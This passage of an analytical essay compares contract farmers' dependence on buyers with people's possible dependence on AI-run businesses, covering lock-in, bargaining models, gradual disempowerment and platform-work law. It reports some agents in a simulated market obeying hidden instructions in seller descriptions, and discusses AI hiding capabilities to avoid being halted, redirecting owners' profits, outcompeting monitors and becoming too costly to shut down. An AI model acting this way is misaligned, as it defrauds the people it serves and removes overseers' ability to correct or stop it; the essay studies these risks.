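The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that reply fastest, but in the mildest case it was 4.5-fold, with agents choosing the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Models from several developers did this, so a seller who lost out because of it might do no better with a buyer that used a different model.

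Some agents were also easy to cheat. The researchers let businesses invent awards and reviews, or hide instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this, while hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and some smaller models to send every payment to the cheating business. If AI buyers behaved like this in farming, a grower with excellent peppers who replied slowly could lose sales to a competitor who grew worse ones but used better software.

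These models are from 2025, and newer ones may have fewer of these weaknesses. Participants in the simulated market also couldn't learn from earlier deals, whereas a real buyer would eventually notice that the peppers were bad.

### Are farmers becoming locked in to AI platforms?

Farmers are starting to use AI themselves, often through large technology companies. *Head in the Cloud* (2026), a report by IPES-Food, an international panel of experts on food systems, describes an alliance between agricultural firms and companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba. The technology companies provide cloud platforms and AI tools that help farmers make decisions, and the agricultural firms combine these with seeds, chemicals and machinery. IPES-Food argues that this gives the companies growing control over how farmers produce food, and that governments should support farmer-led innovations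 instead.

The report's warnings about debt and dependence are predictions. The press release, which Agribook's *Farming by algorithm* reproduces, warns that the expansion "risks increasing farmer debt and accelerating farm loss". Third World Network's *Challenging the false promise of digital agriculture* (2026) also describes the finding as a risk of deeper dependency. Evidence that farmers have trouble leaving a buyer comes from older arrangements, such as the oil palm contracts in Ghana that most farmers regretted signing.

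The prediction is plausible. Suppose an AI adviser with several years of records from a 100-hectare farm raises the farm's yearly income by 30 a hectare. A rival without the records would raise it by only 10 a hectare in the first year and 20 in the second, and would then catch up. Switching would cost the farmer 2,000 in the first year and 1,000 in the second, so the current provider could charge up to 3,000 more than its rival over those two years before the farmer gained by leaving. If the farmer could transfer the records to the rival, this advantage would disappear.

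Researchers could measure this by checking whether established users pay more than new ones for the same service, and by following farmers who switch. They would also have to count the benefits. A farmer who could get sound advice from a phone would need less from the buyer, and an online market that brought in more bids could make a bad price easier to refuse.

A farmer who pays a platform for advice is its customer, so being locked in means higher fees or worse advice, but the farmer can still sell the harvest to anyone. The farmer's dependence would be much more like a chicken grower's if one company gave the advice, supplied the inputs on credit and bought the crop. That company could recommend its own products, and the farmer would have to replace all three services at once to leave.

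### Who gains from the intermediary's power?

At present, the owners of an AI intermediary get the profit. Luna owns nothing, and Andon Labs gets any profit and bears the losses. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents, unlike human agents, get no satisfaction from being paid. When a company uses AI to cut a courier's pay from 90 to 70, the obvious assumption is that the other 20 goes to the company's owners.

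This would be bad for the courier, but governments can tax the owners, break up the company or take it to court, as the Department of Justice did with Koch. The owners also have something to lose if couriers or customers turn against them.

An AI could in principle spend the money on purposes the owners never chose, even if it didn't want money for itself. Suppose the owners tell it to make the business grow, and it keeps spending the profits on more data and computing power. They may accept this while the company's value is rising. If they later want the money back but can no longer run the business without the AI, they depend on it much as growers depend on an integrator. A court could still order the owners to pay the couriers more, but they might need the AI's cooperation to do it.

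Suppliers may also lose money without anyone else gaining. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses in their simulated market to the agents' mistakes, since the agents had no conflicting aims of their own. An AI intermediary might likewise pay its suppliers less to cover the cost of its own mistakes, such as letting tomatoes go to waste.

One could tell these cases apart by checking where the money went and whether the owners can redirect it without the AI's help. In the shops run by Luna and Claudius, people could still overrule the agent, and did. The owners of a larger business would have to test from time to time whether they still can.

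## Could many weak bargaining positions add up to a loss of human control?

A group can have bargaining power even when each member has little. A chicken company can do without any one grower, but it needs somebody to raise its birds. It therefore has to consider what growers might do together and leave them enough money to carry on.

Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, concerns a time when businesses and states no longer need people's work. Contract farming is good evidence about how buyers can take advantage of people they need, but weak evidence about what happens once that need ends. This leaves a gap in the argument from farm contracts to a loss of human control.

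### Being exploited and being unnecessary

A farm horse in 1910 worked hard for its oats, but its owner lost money if it starved. Tractors and motor vehicles then took over the work, and the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Aydin Mohseni uses this example in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. The horses' numbers fell because their owners no longer had a reason to feed so many, not because they worked them too hard.

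Something less drastic happened to British workers during the Industrial Revolution. Power looms displaced hand-weavers, and from about 1790 to 1830 real wages stagnated while output per worker rose quickly. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, attributes the stagnation to workers' lack of bargaining power. But the displaced workers eventually found jobs in the new factories, which still needed people to run them.

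A few contract farmers have been closer to the horses' position, such as the Kenyan pineapple farmers whom Del Monte dropped and the chicken growers in Siler City whose company went bankrupt. They had nothing left to bargain with as suppliers of pineapples or chickens, but they could still look for other work because the rest of the economy ran on human labour. If AI did nearly all work better and more cheaply, people who lost one buyer for their work might not find another.

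Contract farming is therefore a better guide to the transition, when AI-run businesses still need people, than to what might follow. But the transition could affect what follows, because it determines what people own by the time nobody needs their work. A courier who earns 90 a day and spends 65 on living costs saves 25. If pay falls to 70, the courier saves only 5. Over ten years, at 250 working days a year, the courier would save 12,500 instead of 62,500. A 22 percent pay cut would thus remove 80 percent of the money the courier could have put into a house or shares in an AI company. Couriers who have spent those years competing with each other may also have no union to bargain for them.

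### How much would an AI give up for people's help?

Mohseni's model treats humans and AI as two sides dividing one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, the AI gets 1 − x. "The AI" stands for all AI systems together, and the model requires only that they act as if they had goals, not that they want anything in the human sense. People's payoff depends on their share and on how productive it is:

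Human payoff = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had everything, so x was 1, and s was also 1. Their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. With AI, they reach the same payoff when s times x equals 1. The share that leaves them exactly as well off as before, written x_h, is therefore:

x_h = 1/s

If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before.

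The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without people, so at θ = 1 it doesn't need them. To get their help, it has to leave them at least the share that sustains their work and institutions, say 0.1.

An AI that doesn't care about people compares two options. It can keep all the resources and produce a fraction θ of full output, or give people x and work at full productivity with the remaining 1 − x. It gains from the second option only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will give people at most 1 − θ. People come out ahead of the world before AI only if they get more than x_h. A deal can therefore benefit both sides only if:

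θ < 1 − max(sustaining share, x_h)

With s = 4 and a sustaining share of 0.1, θ has to be below 0.75. An AI that could produce 60 percent of its full output alone would give people at most 0.4 of the resources, more than the 0.25 they need, while one that could produce 80 percent alone would give them at most 0.2, which is too little. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones.

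The AI's overall capability does not appear in the condition, because a tenfold increase multiplies what the AI can produce by ten, with or without people. In this model, people should watch how much the AI still needs from them, which may change at a different rate from its test scores.

### Why a deal can leave people worse off than before

People may not get a deal that benefits both sides, even if one exists. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point (what they would have without a deal), which may be worse than where they started. The grower in the earlier example accepted 90 for a chicken house that had cost 100. People could likewise accept a peaceful deal with AI and be worse off than before AI existed. If bargaining broke down, they could lose much of what they had even without a war, because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

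The table continues the example with s = 4 and a sustaining share of 0.1. It assumes people would lose half their earlier payoff if bargaining failed. A figure of 100 means they are as well off as before AI.

| AI's independence (θ) | AIs compete fully for people's help | Equal bargaining power | AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155 | 126 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 137 | 103 | 52 |
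| 0.8 | 87 | 70 | 52 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With equal bargaining power, people fall behind when θ is only a little above 0.5, well before the limit of 0.75. Competition between AIs raises what people get, but once θ reaches 1, an AI that doesn't care about people gains nothing by paying them, however many AIs compete.

The last column is the closest to a sole buyer dealing with growers who have already built their chicken houses. Even an AI that could produce nothing without people could pay them just enough to keep them working, which here leaves them with about half of what they had before. The buyer's need for people keeps their income above some minimum, but that minimum can be very low. Judging by growers' household incomes, real chicken companies have mostly paid well above it, perhaps because they have to attract people who haven't built yet and can still refuse. People as a whole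 may not get a similar chance to refuse AI before they depend on it.

Mohseni also considers groups of people who bargain separately with an AI. If the AI can get the same input from any of several identical groups, each group receives only its disagreement payoff (what it would have without a deal), however badly the AI needs the input. To get more, the groups would have to control the input jointly. A chicken company with more growers than it needs has the same advantage over growers who bargain separately.

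People could also gain leverage if they could cause the AI losses. If it no longer needed their work at all, people in the example would have to be able to destroy or withhold more than a quarter of its output to stay ahead. But the same loss might matter less as the AI's output grew. A loss of 30 that is serious for an AI producing 100 would be minor for one producing 1,000.

### What does the model take for granted?

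The condition on θ follows from the model, but Mohseni assumes the trends that would cause people to fail to meet it. These are that more capable AI will need people less, bargain more effectively, be able to harm people more if talks fail, and be harmed less by anything people do in return. The trends are plausible but unproven. If the economy keeps creating new tasks that only people can do, AI may continue to depend on them.

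The outlook also changes if the AI cares about people, since it will then give them more than it has to. An AI that needs nothing from people will provide for them only if it puts enough weight on their welfare to outweigh the output it gives up. In the example, that weight has to be at least 28 percent when the AI can produce 1 unit of output with all the resources, 80 percent when it can produce 10, and 98 percent when it can produce 100. The exact percentages depend on how one measures output and welfare, so only the upward trend means much.

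One objection is that a richer world will need fewer resources to satisfy people. Mohseni agrees, but replies that an AI with no concern for people still has no reason to satisfy them. Growth does make it easier for an AI that cares somewhat about people to satisfy them. If the productivity of human-held resources grew as fast as the AI's capability, the minimum weight in the example would stay at 28 percent. The claim that AI must care almost perfectly therefore depends on its demand for resources growing much faster than people's ability to make do with less.

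An AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts that they would then keep what they had before. But an AI with open-ended goals could use the same land, energy and materials as people, so it might take those resources without being hostile. This matters particularly for farmers, because a farm needs a lot of land.

Even AI systems that care about people might lose out to ones that don't. Suppose AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and the caring ones leave 25 percent to people. If monitors catch half of the uncaring ones and confiscate 40 percent of their resources, the uncaring ones lose an average of 20 percent. They still keep more than the caring ones, so they spread faster. This calculation assumes that nobody prefers to deal with the caring systems. A good reputation can help a chicken company attract growers, but it would not help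 an AI that needs no growers.

### Will there always be work for people?

Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task. The amount of AI is limited, so it would be most profitable to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. But Smith recognises that it might be profitable to starve people if the energy they use could run more AI instead.

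Mohseni replies that people can be useful and still get a deal that leaves them worse off than before. In the example with s = 4, their contribution has to be worth more than a quarter of the AI's full output to avoid this. A contribution of 5 percent would mean there was still demand for human work, but it wouldn't provide much of a living.

The farming record partly supports each side. American companies still need chicken growers, and this has kept most growers in business. But continued demand for a kind of work doesn't protect everyone who does it, or the price they get. The number of growers fell by a fifth between 2002 and 2012 even though production rose, and growers with only one company nearby earned less than similar growers with more choice.

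Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, expects people to keep an advantage because people care about other people. Someone might prefer a human barista or nurse even if a machine did the job better. This seems likely for some jobs, though chicken farming is no test of it because shoppers rarely know who raised the bird. But customers need an income to pay the barista. If people earned their income only by serving each other, they would still need land, food and energy, which AI-run businesses might also be bidding for.

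### What would make the loss irreversible?

Paula and Dale Boles took 20 years to pay off the loan on their chicken houses, but they did get out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* emphasises that a failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who calls human disempowerment permanent has to explain why humans would have no realistic way to regain control.

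The paper describes one way this could happen. People hand important decisions to AI because it seems more capable or reliable. Then the institutions that let them challenge those decisions or change the AI's goals weaken, and eventually there is no way to restore those institutions. Each step could be reasonable on its own. The paper presents this outcome as avoidable and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

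If people lose the skills to do a job themselves, they could become unable to take it back from AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that people will forget how to run the systems they have handed over. The skills that matter are those people would need if they switched the AI off, or to judge whether it was working properly. *Who's in Charge?* points out that someone who navigates by satellite isn't disempowered by forgetting how to steer by the stars. Contract farming has mostly left the important skills intact, because growers still look after the birds every day. But a company that gave its buying and planning to AI might have nobody left after ten years who could do either.

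Alternatives can disappear as well. American farmers are free to raise chickens independently, but they would struggle to find a buyer because nearly all meat chickens are raised under contract. One farmer could not restore that alternative alone. Independent growers need slaughter plants that will take their birds, and those plants need enough independent growers to stay busy, so each side has reason to wait for the other.

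Finally, switching the AI off may become too expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to shutting down a power grid, which a country could do only at immense cost. They expect dependence on AI to be self-reinforcing, because once AI sets the pace of business, people need more AI to keep up.

An invented example shows how this might happen without anyone wanting it. A food distributor uses AI to match farms with shops, but could spend 2 million a year to keep its old planning staff employed and trained. If it ever had to switch the AI off, the disruption would cost 5 million with the staff and 80 million without them. Counting everyone's losses, the staff are worth keeping if the chance of a shutdown is above 2.7 percent a year. But if farms and shops would bear 60 million of the extra 75 million and the distributor only 15 million, the distributor saves money by dismissing the staff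 unless the chance is above 13 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, dismissing them would save the distributor money, but the expected losses to farms and shops would be larger than those savings.

A competitor that has already dismissed its staff puts further pressure on the distributor. Keeping a fallback may also give the distributor false confidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that several apparently separate fallbacks can fail together if they rely on the same communications or infrastructure. For example, the distributor's planners could do little if all their records were on the system that had failed.

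People can secure good terms most easily before any of this happens, just as a farmer bargains best before building. Waiting is risky, according to Mohseni, because a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. People might therefore rationally halt AI development even when both sides could gain from continuing. They may also misjudge when to halt it, because if they would stop any AI that looked highly capable, even a well-meaning capable AI would have a reason to hide what it can do.

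### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. Jedlička expects conflict, whereas in these accounts each change reinforces the next and society moves towards disaster without much resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural protesters smashed threshing machines during the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than the workers whom earlier machines replaced.

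Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger job protection than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Countries could therefore take different paths, and if one failed, the others might take it as a warning.

People can resist, and any account that treats them as spectators has a serious weakness. Indebted oil palm farmers in the Philippines stopped repaying their loans, and Urban Company's beauticians in India won 12 of their 13 demands. But in both cases the other side needed something from them. A sit-in by beauticians hurts a company that has no other way to provide facials. The Luddites and the Swing rioters had less success, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived.

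Dependence can also lead people to defend the system. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and who oppose anyone trying to restrain it. Some chicken growers already defend the tournament, and a grower who owes the bank for four chicken houses has good reason to fear a rule that might drive the company away. People may also like interactions that weaken them. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand. But in separate feedback data, users gave higher ratings to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Those conversations were mostly about personal matters rather than work, so the ratings are only weak evidence that resistance may come late.

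### Does economic weakness become political weakness?

Growers who can't outbargain a company can still use their votes or the courts against it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar reply to fears of gradual disempowerment. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI and owned by identifiable people. If such companies became rich, governments could tax them and distribute the money. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an AI-run company grow only after it had proved trustworthy.

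The Koch Foods case supports this view, since growers who had to accept the company's contract got its exit penalties removed with the government's help. The new American laws that let drivers bargain collectively also support it.

Other evidence is less encouraging. The government sued Koch about nine years after the alleged penalties began and has postponed the rule on tournament pay. Many growers also expect companies to retaliate against anyone who complains, which must discourage some from speaking publicly.

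None of this proves that growers are politically weak because they depend on one buyer. They numbered only about 20,000 in 2012, too few to swing many elections however rich they were, and some oppose new rules. A better test would compare growers in areas with one company to growers who can choose among several. If the first group were less willing to join an association or testify against a company, even after allowing for income, dependence would be a likely cause.

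The growers' legal victories also relied on outsiders. The officials who sued Koch didn't depend on Koch, and the taxes that paid them came from the rest of the economy. If most people depended on a few AI-run businesses, there would be fewer outsiders to help. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how a government's finances might change. The most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output, is:

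L / (1 + εL)

L is labour's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxes shrink the amount of work that can be taxed. If ε is 1, a fall in L from 60 to 10 percent reduces the maximum from 37.5 percent of output to about 9 percent. The government would then have to rely mainly on other taxes, perhaps on AI. Irwin and colleagues also compare this to a state that relies on oil, and they want governments to tax AI use before it happens.

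The reply by Arbel and colleagues is convincing as long as governments still answer to voters. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. People might keep the right to vote while politicians paid less attention to their votes. But a government whose income came from taxing AI could afford to be generous, and voters could punish one that wasn't. The growers' experience is compatible with either outcome.

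### Is the real danger a few powerful owners?

The evidence from contract farming supports concern about powerful owners more directly than concern about AI itself. People at Koch allegedly designed the exit penalties, which required no advanced technology. AI could give such owners far more power even if it had no goals of its own.

In Mohseni's model, if AI remains a tool, the people who control it become the other side of the bargain, and how everyone else fares depends on how much those people care about them. An AI with its own goals might still need some people much longer than others. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls something the AI depends on, such as computing, stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else comes to depend on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

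Average income would not show such a split. In a group of 100 people, each might have an income of 100 before AI. Afterwards, five owners might have 1,000 each and the other 95 people 60 each. The average would have risen to 107, although 95 people would be worse off.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentrated ownership isn't enough to make the loss of control permanent. One also has to explain why the usual limits on owners would fail. Owners die, quarrel and sell their companies, and until now they have needed workers, customers and police officers who could turn against them. AI could remove several of these limits at once. An owner with a fully automated business and security force would have much less to fear from a strike or a riot than any chicken company does.

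Which danger is greater matters in practice. Suppose a government gave every citizen an equal share in the country's AI companies. That would deal with the danger from a few powerful owners, and it would have helped the 95 people in the example. But if nobody could run the companies without AI, or do without what they produced, the citizens would be in the position of a grower who holds shares in the chicken company. They would receive dividends for as long as the companies chose to pay them, and would have no practical way to force the companies to continue.

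## Which protections have helped farmers, and could they help people who depend on AI?

The settlement that ended Koch Foods' exit penalties made it cheaper for growers to leave but didn't change the tournament. Most protections for farmers also deal with only one weakness. A dependent seller may have no other buyer, no way to check the buyer's grading, no say over the terms, or no allies, and a remedy for one of these problems can fail because of another.

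### Somewhere else to go

American growers with several companies nearby earned more than growers with one, and Ugandan farmers got more for their maize where an additional large buyer operated. Governments can rarely create a new buyer, but they can stop the existing one from punishing people who look for alternatives. A 2024 US rule forbids meat and poultry companies to retaliate against farmers who explore business with another company, though it may be rescinded, as Wicks describes in *Three Biden-era competition rules marked for rescission under Trump Administration's regulatory agenda*.

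For a freelancer or a driver, the closest equivalent is being able to take a good rating to another platform. In June 2026 the ILO, the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted Convention 193, the first treaty devoted to platform work. De Stefano (2026) sets out its main articles in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. Under the convention, workers may ask to see, correct and erase the data a platform holds about them, but the article on data doesn't mention moving it elsewhere. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 does give workers a right to take their data with them, including ratings and reviews.

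The value of that right depends on whether clients on the new platform trust the ratings. Without her reviews, the freelancer in the earlier example would lose 6,240 by moving, because she would earn 18 an hour instead of 30 for the first 26 weeks. If clients partly trusted her old reviews and paid 27 from the start, she would lose only 1,560 (3 an hour for 20 hours a week over 26 weeks). Her current platform could then take at most 0.75 more an hour, instead of 3, over two years before she would gain by leaving. If clients ignored the old reviews, the right would be worth nothing to her. Any unfair ratings would also transfer along with the fair ones.

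The right to erase data may matter as much. Platforms would be less able to tailor pay to a courier who could erase the record of which badly paid jobs they had accepted, although the Convention lets national record-keeping laws limit this right.

Using several apps at once is the simplest protection, and many drivers already do it. But it can conflict with paying people for waiting. Suppose the law requires companies to pay 12 an hour for time spent logged in without a job. A courier logged in to two apps would collect 24 for the same idle hour, so each company would want couriers to commit to one app. The apps could split the 12, but they would have to share records of who was logged in, which would let them track couriers more closely.

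### A fair measure of the work

Vietnamese dairy farmers invested more once an independent laboratory could check the company's results. Chicken growers can be treated unfairly even when the scales are accurate, because they are compared with each other and some may get weaker chicks. The postponed federal rule on growers' pay would require companies to design and run their rankings fairly and to document how they do it. An inspector could then review the documents even if no grower dared to complain.

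Platform law relies on explanations and reviews instead. Under Convention 193, a worker can ask for a written explanation when an automated system makes a significant decision that harms their access to work. They can also ask for a review if the system withholds money, suspends or closes an account, or ends the relationship. The platform must ensure "appropriate human involvement". The EU directive also includes human review of significant decisions and a right to contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

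De Stefano, who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, reads the Convention as requiring review by a person who can weigh the worker's version of events and reverse the decision. That reading is sensible, but governments could require less, because the text calls for a review only "as appropriate" and doesn't define human involvement. De Stefano also argues that "suspension" can cover shadow blocking. If courts disagree, a platform could avoid a review by sending an account little or no work instead of closing it.

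Even a conscientious human reviewer is a weaker safeguard than the Vietnamese laboratory, because the reviewer usually works for the platform and looks at the platform's own evidence. This is more like having the dairy company test the milk again. We can't judge Chicago's reviewers from its reinstatement rate of under 4 percent, because nobody knows how many of the deactivations were mistakes. An inspector could test the reviewers by secretly adding cases where the right answer is already known. If they upheld 90 out of 100 deactivations that were plainly wrong, human review would offer very little protection.

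An AI chosen by the worker might do better than a hurried employee if it had access to the same records and wasn't another copy of the model that made the decision.

### Terms the buyer can't rewrite

In 2015 the private-law institute UNIDROIT and two United Nations agencies, FAO and IFAD, published a *Legal Guide on Contract Farming*. It covers a contract from the negotiations to the last delivery, including who bears the loss when the weather ruins a crop and how to settle a dispute without going to court. Buyers don't have to follow its advice, and a farmer with a loan and only one buyer can't insist on the clauses it recommends. The guide is probably more useful to a government drafting a law or a cooperative with a lawyer.

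In 2019 the EU adopted a directive that bans certain unfair practices by buyers of food, such as paying late, cancelling orders for perishable goods at the last minute and changing a contract unilaterally. Farmers can't sign these protections away. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Unfair Trading Practices Directive* (2025) could not confirm that unfair practices had fallen substantially, though it found signs of improvement, particularly in late payments. Some countries did not fully adopt the rules until December 2022, and the directive's effect is hard to separate from the effects of a pandemic, a war and rising prices.

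Other evidence is less encouraging. In a survey of food and drink companies by their trade body, 62 percent reported an increase in unfair practices over the previous five years, according to FoodDrinkEurope's *European Commission report confirms unfair trading practices still hurting Europe’s agri-food chain* (2025). The survey covered manufacturers rather than farmers, and some of the reported increase may reflect companies noticing more unfair practices after learning which ones are illegal.

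According to the evaluation, only 52 percent of suppliers in a 2024 survey knew where to file a complaint. When asked why suppliers stay silent, 29 percent of respondents cited fear of retaliation, 20 percent thought some practices were customary, and 19 percent didn't trust the authorities to act. The directive lets farmers' organisations complain on behalf of their members, which ought to reduce the fear of retaliation, but none had used this power.

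Authorities therefore had to start many cases themselves. They opened 4,610 investigations between 2021 and 2024, but Spain, Italy, Cyprus and Hungary carried out 90 percent of them, while 13 countries carried out fewer than five each. About a third of the completed investigations found an infringement, 754 in all. Fines from 2022 to 2024 came to €41.9 million, or very roughly €55,000 per infringement. A large buyer that saves €20,000 by paying late, and has a one-in-ten chance of such a fine, would still gain on average. The Commission also found that naming offenders publicly works fairly well, especially against companies that sell to consumers.

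AI might make this sort of enforcement easier. An inspector who suspects a vegetable buyer of cheating has to find old emails and witnesses who are afraid to talk. An inspector with access to an AI-run buyer's system could submit the same delivery twice, changing only the farmer's debts, and check whether the grade differed, so no farmer would have to come forward. The inspector would need a legal right to test the system and some assurance that the company hadn't supplied a version that treats farmers more fairly than the one it normally uses.

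The Commission planned to propose a revision of the directive by the end of 2026. On 2 December, the Austrian retail association HV objected in *Bauern & Händler schützen statt internationale FMCG-Industrie stärken* (2026) that the plans would strengthen multinational manufacturers instead of farmers. Retailers have an obvious interest in this argument, but it has some merit, because a rule that protects every supplier from every buyer will sometimes protect a large manufacturer from a small shop.

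### The American rule on growers' pay

USDA's January 2025 rule would require chicken companies to compare growers fairly in the tournament and bar them from cutting a grower's pay because of a low rank. It would presume a violation if payments based on rank exceeded a set limit. Companies would also have to disclose certain information when they ask growers to invest more.

Craig Watts's old contract shows why a limit is needed as well as a ban. It paid an average of 5 cents a pound. Suppose the bottom grower got 4 cents and the top grower got 6. A company could comply with the ban by calling 4 cents the base rate and the rest a bonus. Every grower would earn the same as before, and a fifth of total pay would still depend on rank, which is what the limit is meant to restrict. Growers would at least know their minimum pay before they borrowed.

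In May 2026 the department postponed the rule from 1 July 2026 to 31 December 2027. It explained in the Federal Register that Congress had encouraged a delay, and that the rule would at first cost companies and growers about $5.2 million a year in administration, with benefits the department couldn't quantify. The delay would save growers $374,000 over ten years, or less than $20 each if spread over 20,000 growers, mostly in time spent reading new contracts and disclosures.

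The department's better argument is that weaker incentives could waste feed, on which companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Growers tend to raise birds more efficiently under tournaments than under other contracts. If the feed bill is $20 billion and weaker incentives waste 0.1% of it, the loss is $20 million a year, nearly four times the administrative cost. Nobody knows whether feed would be wasted, because there is almost no research on tournaments that pay bonuses but make no deductions.

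This can be checked, though, because a court settlement in *United States v. Cargill Meat Solutions* already bans cuts to growers' base pay and limits performance pay at the companies it covers. The department replied that the settlement lacks the rules on fair comparison and investment. That is true, but the department's main worry is about incentives, and comparing feed use before and after the settlement would test that directly.

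Industry commenters called the evidence for the rule anecdotal and argued that companies have no reason to give growers poor chicks or feed. They also expected more spending on lawsuits, computer systems and new contracts, and higher shop prices. Growers and their supporters warned that more farms would fail during the delay, and that growers were too afraid of retaliation to give the department the information it wanted. About 2,700 of the 2,800 comments opposed the delay, but some 2,600 were form letters, so the count is better evidence of organised campaigning than of how many people held that view. The department acknowledged that growers would get most of the rule's benefits and companies would bear most of its costs, so the delay helps companies at growers' expense.

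The rule's future became more doubtful in July. Wicks reported that the administration was considering delaying it further or withdrawing it. The administration also planned to scrap the rule against retaliation and the rule requiring companies to disclose growers' past earnings and turnover. Wallace (2026), in *USDA reviews beef grades, rescinds Biden-era rules*, counted three rules marked for removal. But Inklebarger (2026), in *Watchdog group blasts USDA move to roll back poultry and livestock protections*, described the pay rule as postponed and only the other two as proposed for removal.

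The National Chicken Council strongly supported the plans, according to DRGNews' *National Chicken Council supports federal deregulatory efforts* (2026). The two largest general farm organisations, the American Farm Bureau Federation and the National Farmers Union, jointly opposed them. They argued that growers can lose money for reasons they can't control, and that removing the rules would shift more influence to large processors, as Martin reports in *Farm Advocates Defend Livestock Fairness Rules* (2026).

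### Where platform law stands

The EU directive has also run into delays. It tackles the terms of platform work mainly by presuming that a worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). An employee typically gets a minimum wage and sick pay, which a courier would struggle to negotiate alone.

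Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had acted by the day before, when about half of the other 24 countries were still debating bills (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Lithuania appears to be the fourth, judging by Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and most of them will have to wait for this protection. The late countries risk fines.

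Employment doesn't fully protect workers either. German food delivery companies can have subcontractors employ the couriers. The platform's software then still directs the work, but another firm owes the wages. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a proposal to make platforms employ couriers directly.

The ILO's Convention received 406 votes in favour and 8 against. According to Bot Populi, the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain, India, Japan, Canada and Australia were among the 14 governments that abstained. The Uber drivers and Urban Company beauticians discussed earlier work in countries whose governments did not vote for it. A convention binds only countries that ratify it, and this one gives them a good deal of discretion. Employees must get at least any minimum wage that applies, but governments need only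 consider something similar for the self-employed.

The Convention also covers only work that people do through platforms. A farmer who sells peppers to an AI-run buyer is selling goods, so the Convention probably wouldn't apply. The EU's food directive might protect that farmer, but neither law would do much for someone who sells candles through an AI-run shop. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* similarly objects that the risks of automated management aren't exclusive to platforms. If AI comes to run ordinary wholesalers and shops, laws that cover only particular industries will keep leaving people out.

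### Bargaining together

In the earlier chicken house example, a grower received 60 when the integrator could give the flock to someone else with an empty house. Suppose ten such growers negotiate jointly, and there is still only one empty house. If talks fail, the integrator makes 60 from that house, and the growers salvage 20 each, or 200 in total. The ten flocks are worth 1,600, which leaves 1,340 for the two sides to split evenly. The growers receive 200 + 670 = 870, or 87 each, which is 27 more than before, without finding another buyer or improving their houses.

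Cooperatives seem to raise the prices farmers get, at least in some places. In 2008 Tanguy Bernard and two colleagues found that Ethiopian grain cooperatives got their members higher prices than similar farmers got without one. But members didn't sell a larger share of their harvest. Farmers who join a cooperative may also differ from those who don't in ways that no comparison can fully account for. The European Commission found that farmers outside a producer organisation tended to be more exposed to economic risk when a buyer treated them unfairly.

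A cooperative also has running costs, and if its members sell instead to a trader who offers more, it may be unable to deliver what it promised a buyer.

Chicken growers can't use an ordinary marketing cooperative because they don't own the birds they raise. They would need an association that bargains over fees. Since 1967, American law has forbidden buyers to punish farmers for joining one, but a company can still refuse to negotiate with the association and keep offering each grower the standard contract. The new state laws for ride-hailing drivers are more promising because they create a right to bargain collectively.

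Convention 193 extends freedom of association and the right to bargain to all platform workers, including the self-employed. De Stefano argues that the right to bargain should cover the software, including how it sets pay and ranks people. He also thinks the treaty's limits on the use of personal data should stop a platform from mining its records to predict who might organise. The treaty wouldn't stop managers from joining workers' chat groups, as Urban Company's managers did.

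AI could make it cheaper to run an association. A few couriers with a capable agent could compare thousands of pay records and draft a counter-offer overnight. But the agent can't make the couriers refuse bad work together. If the platform can see who needs money that week, it can weaken a joint refusal by making offers to those couriers first.

### Which protections outlast the need for people?

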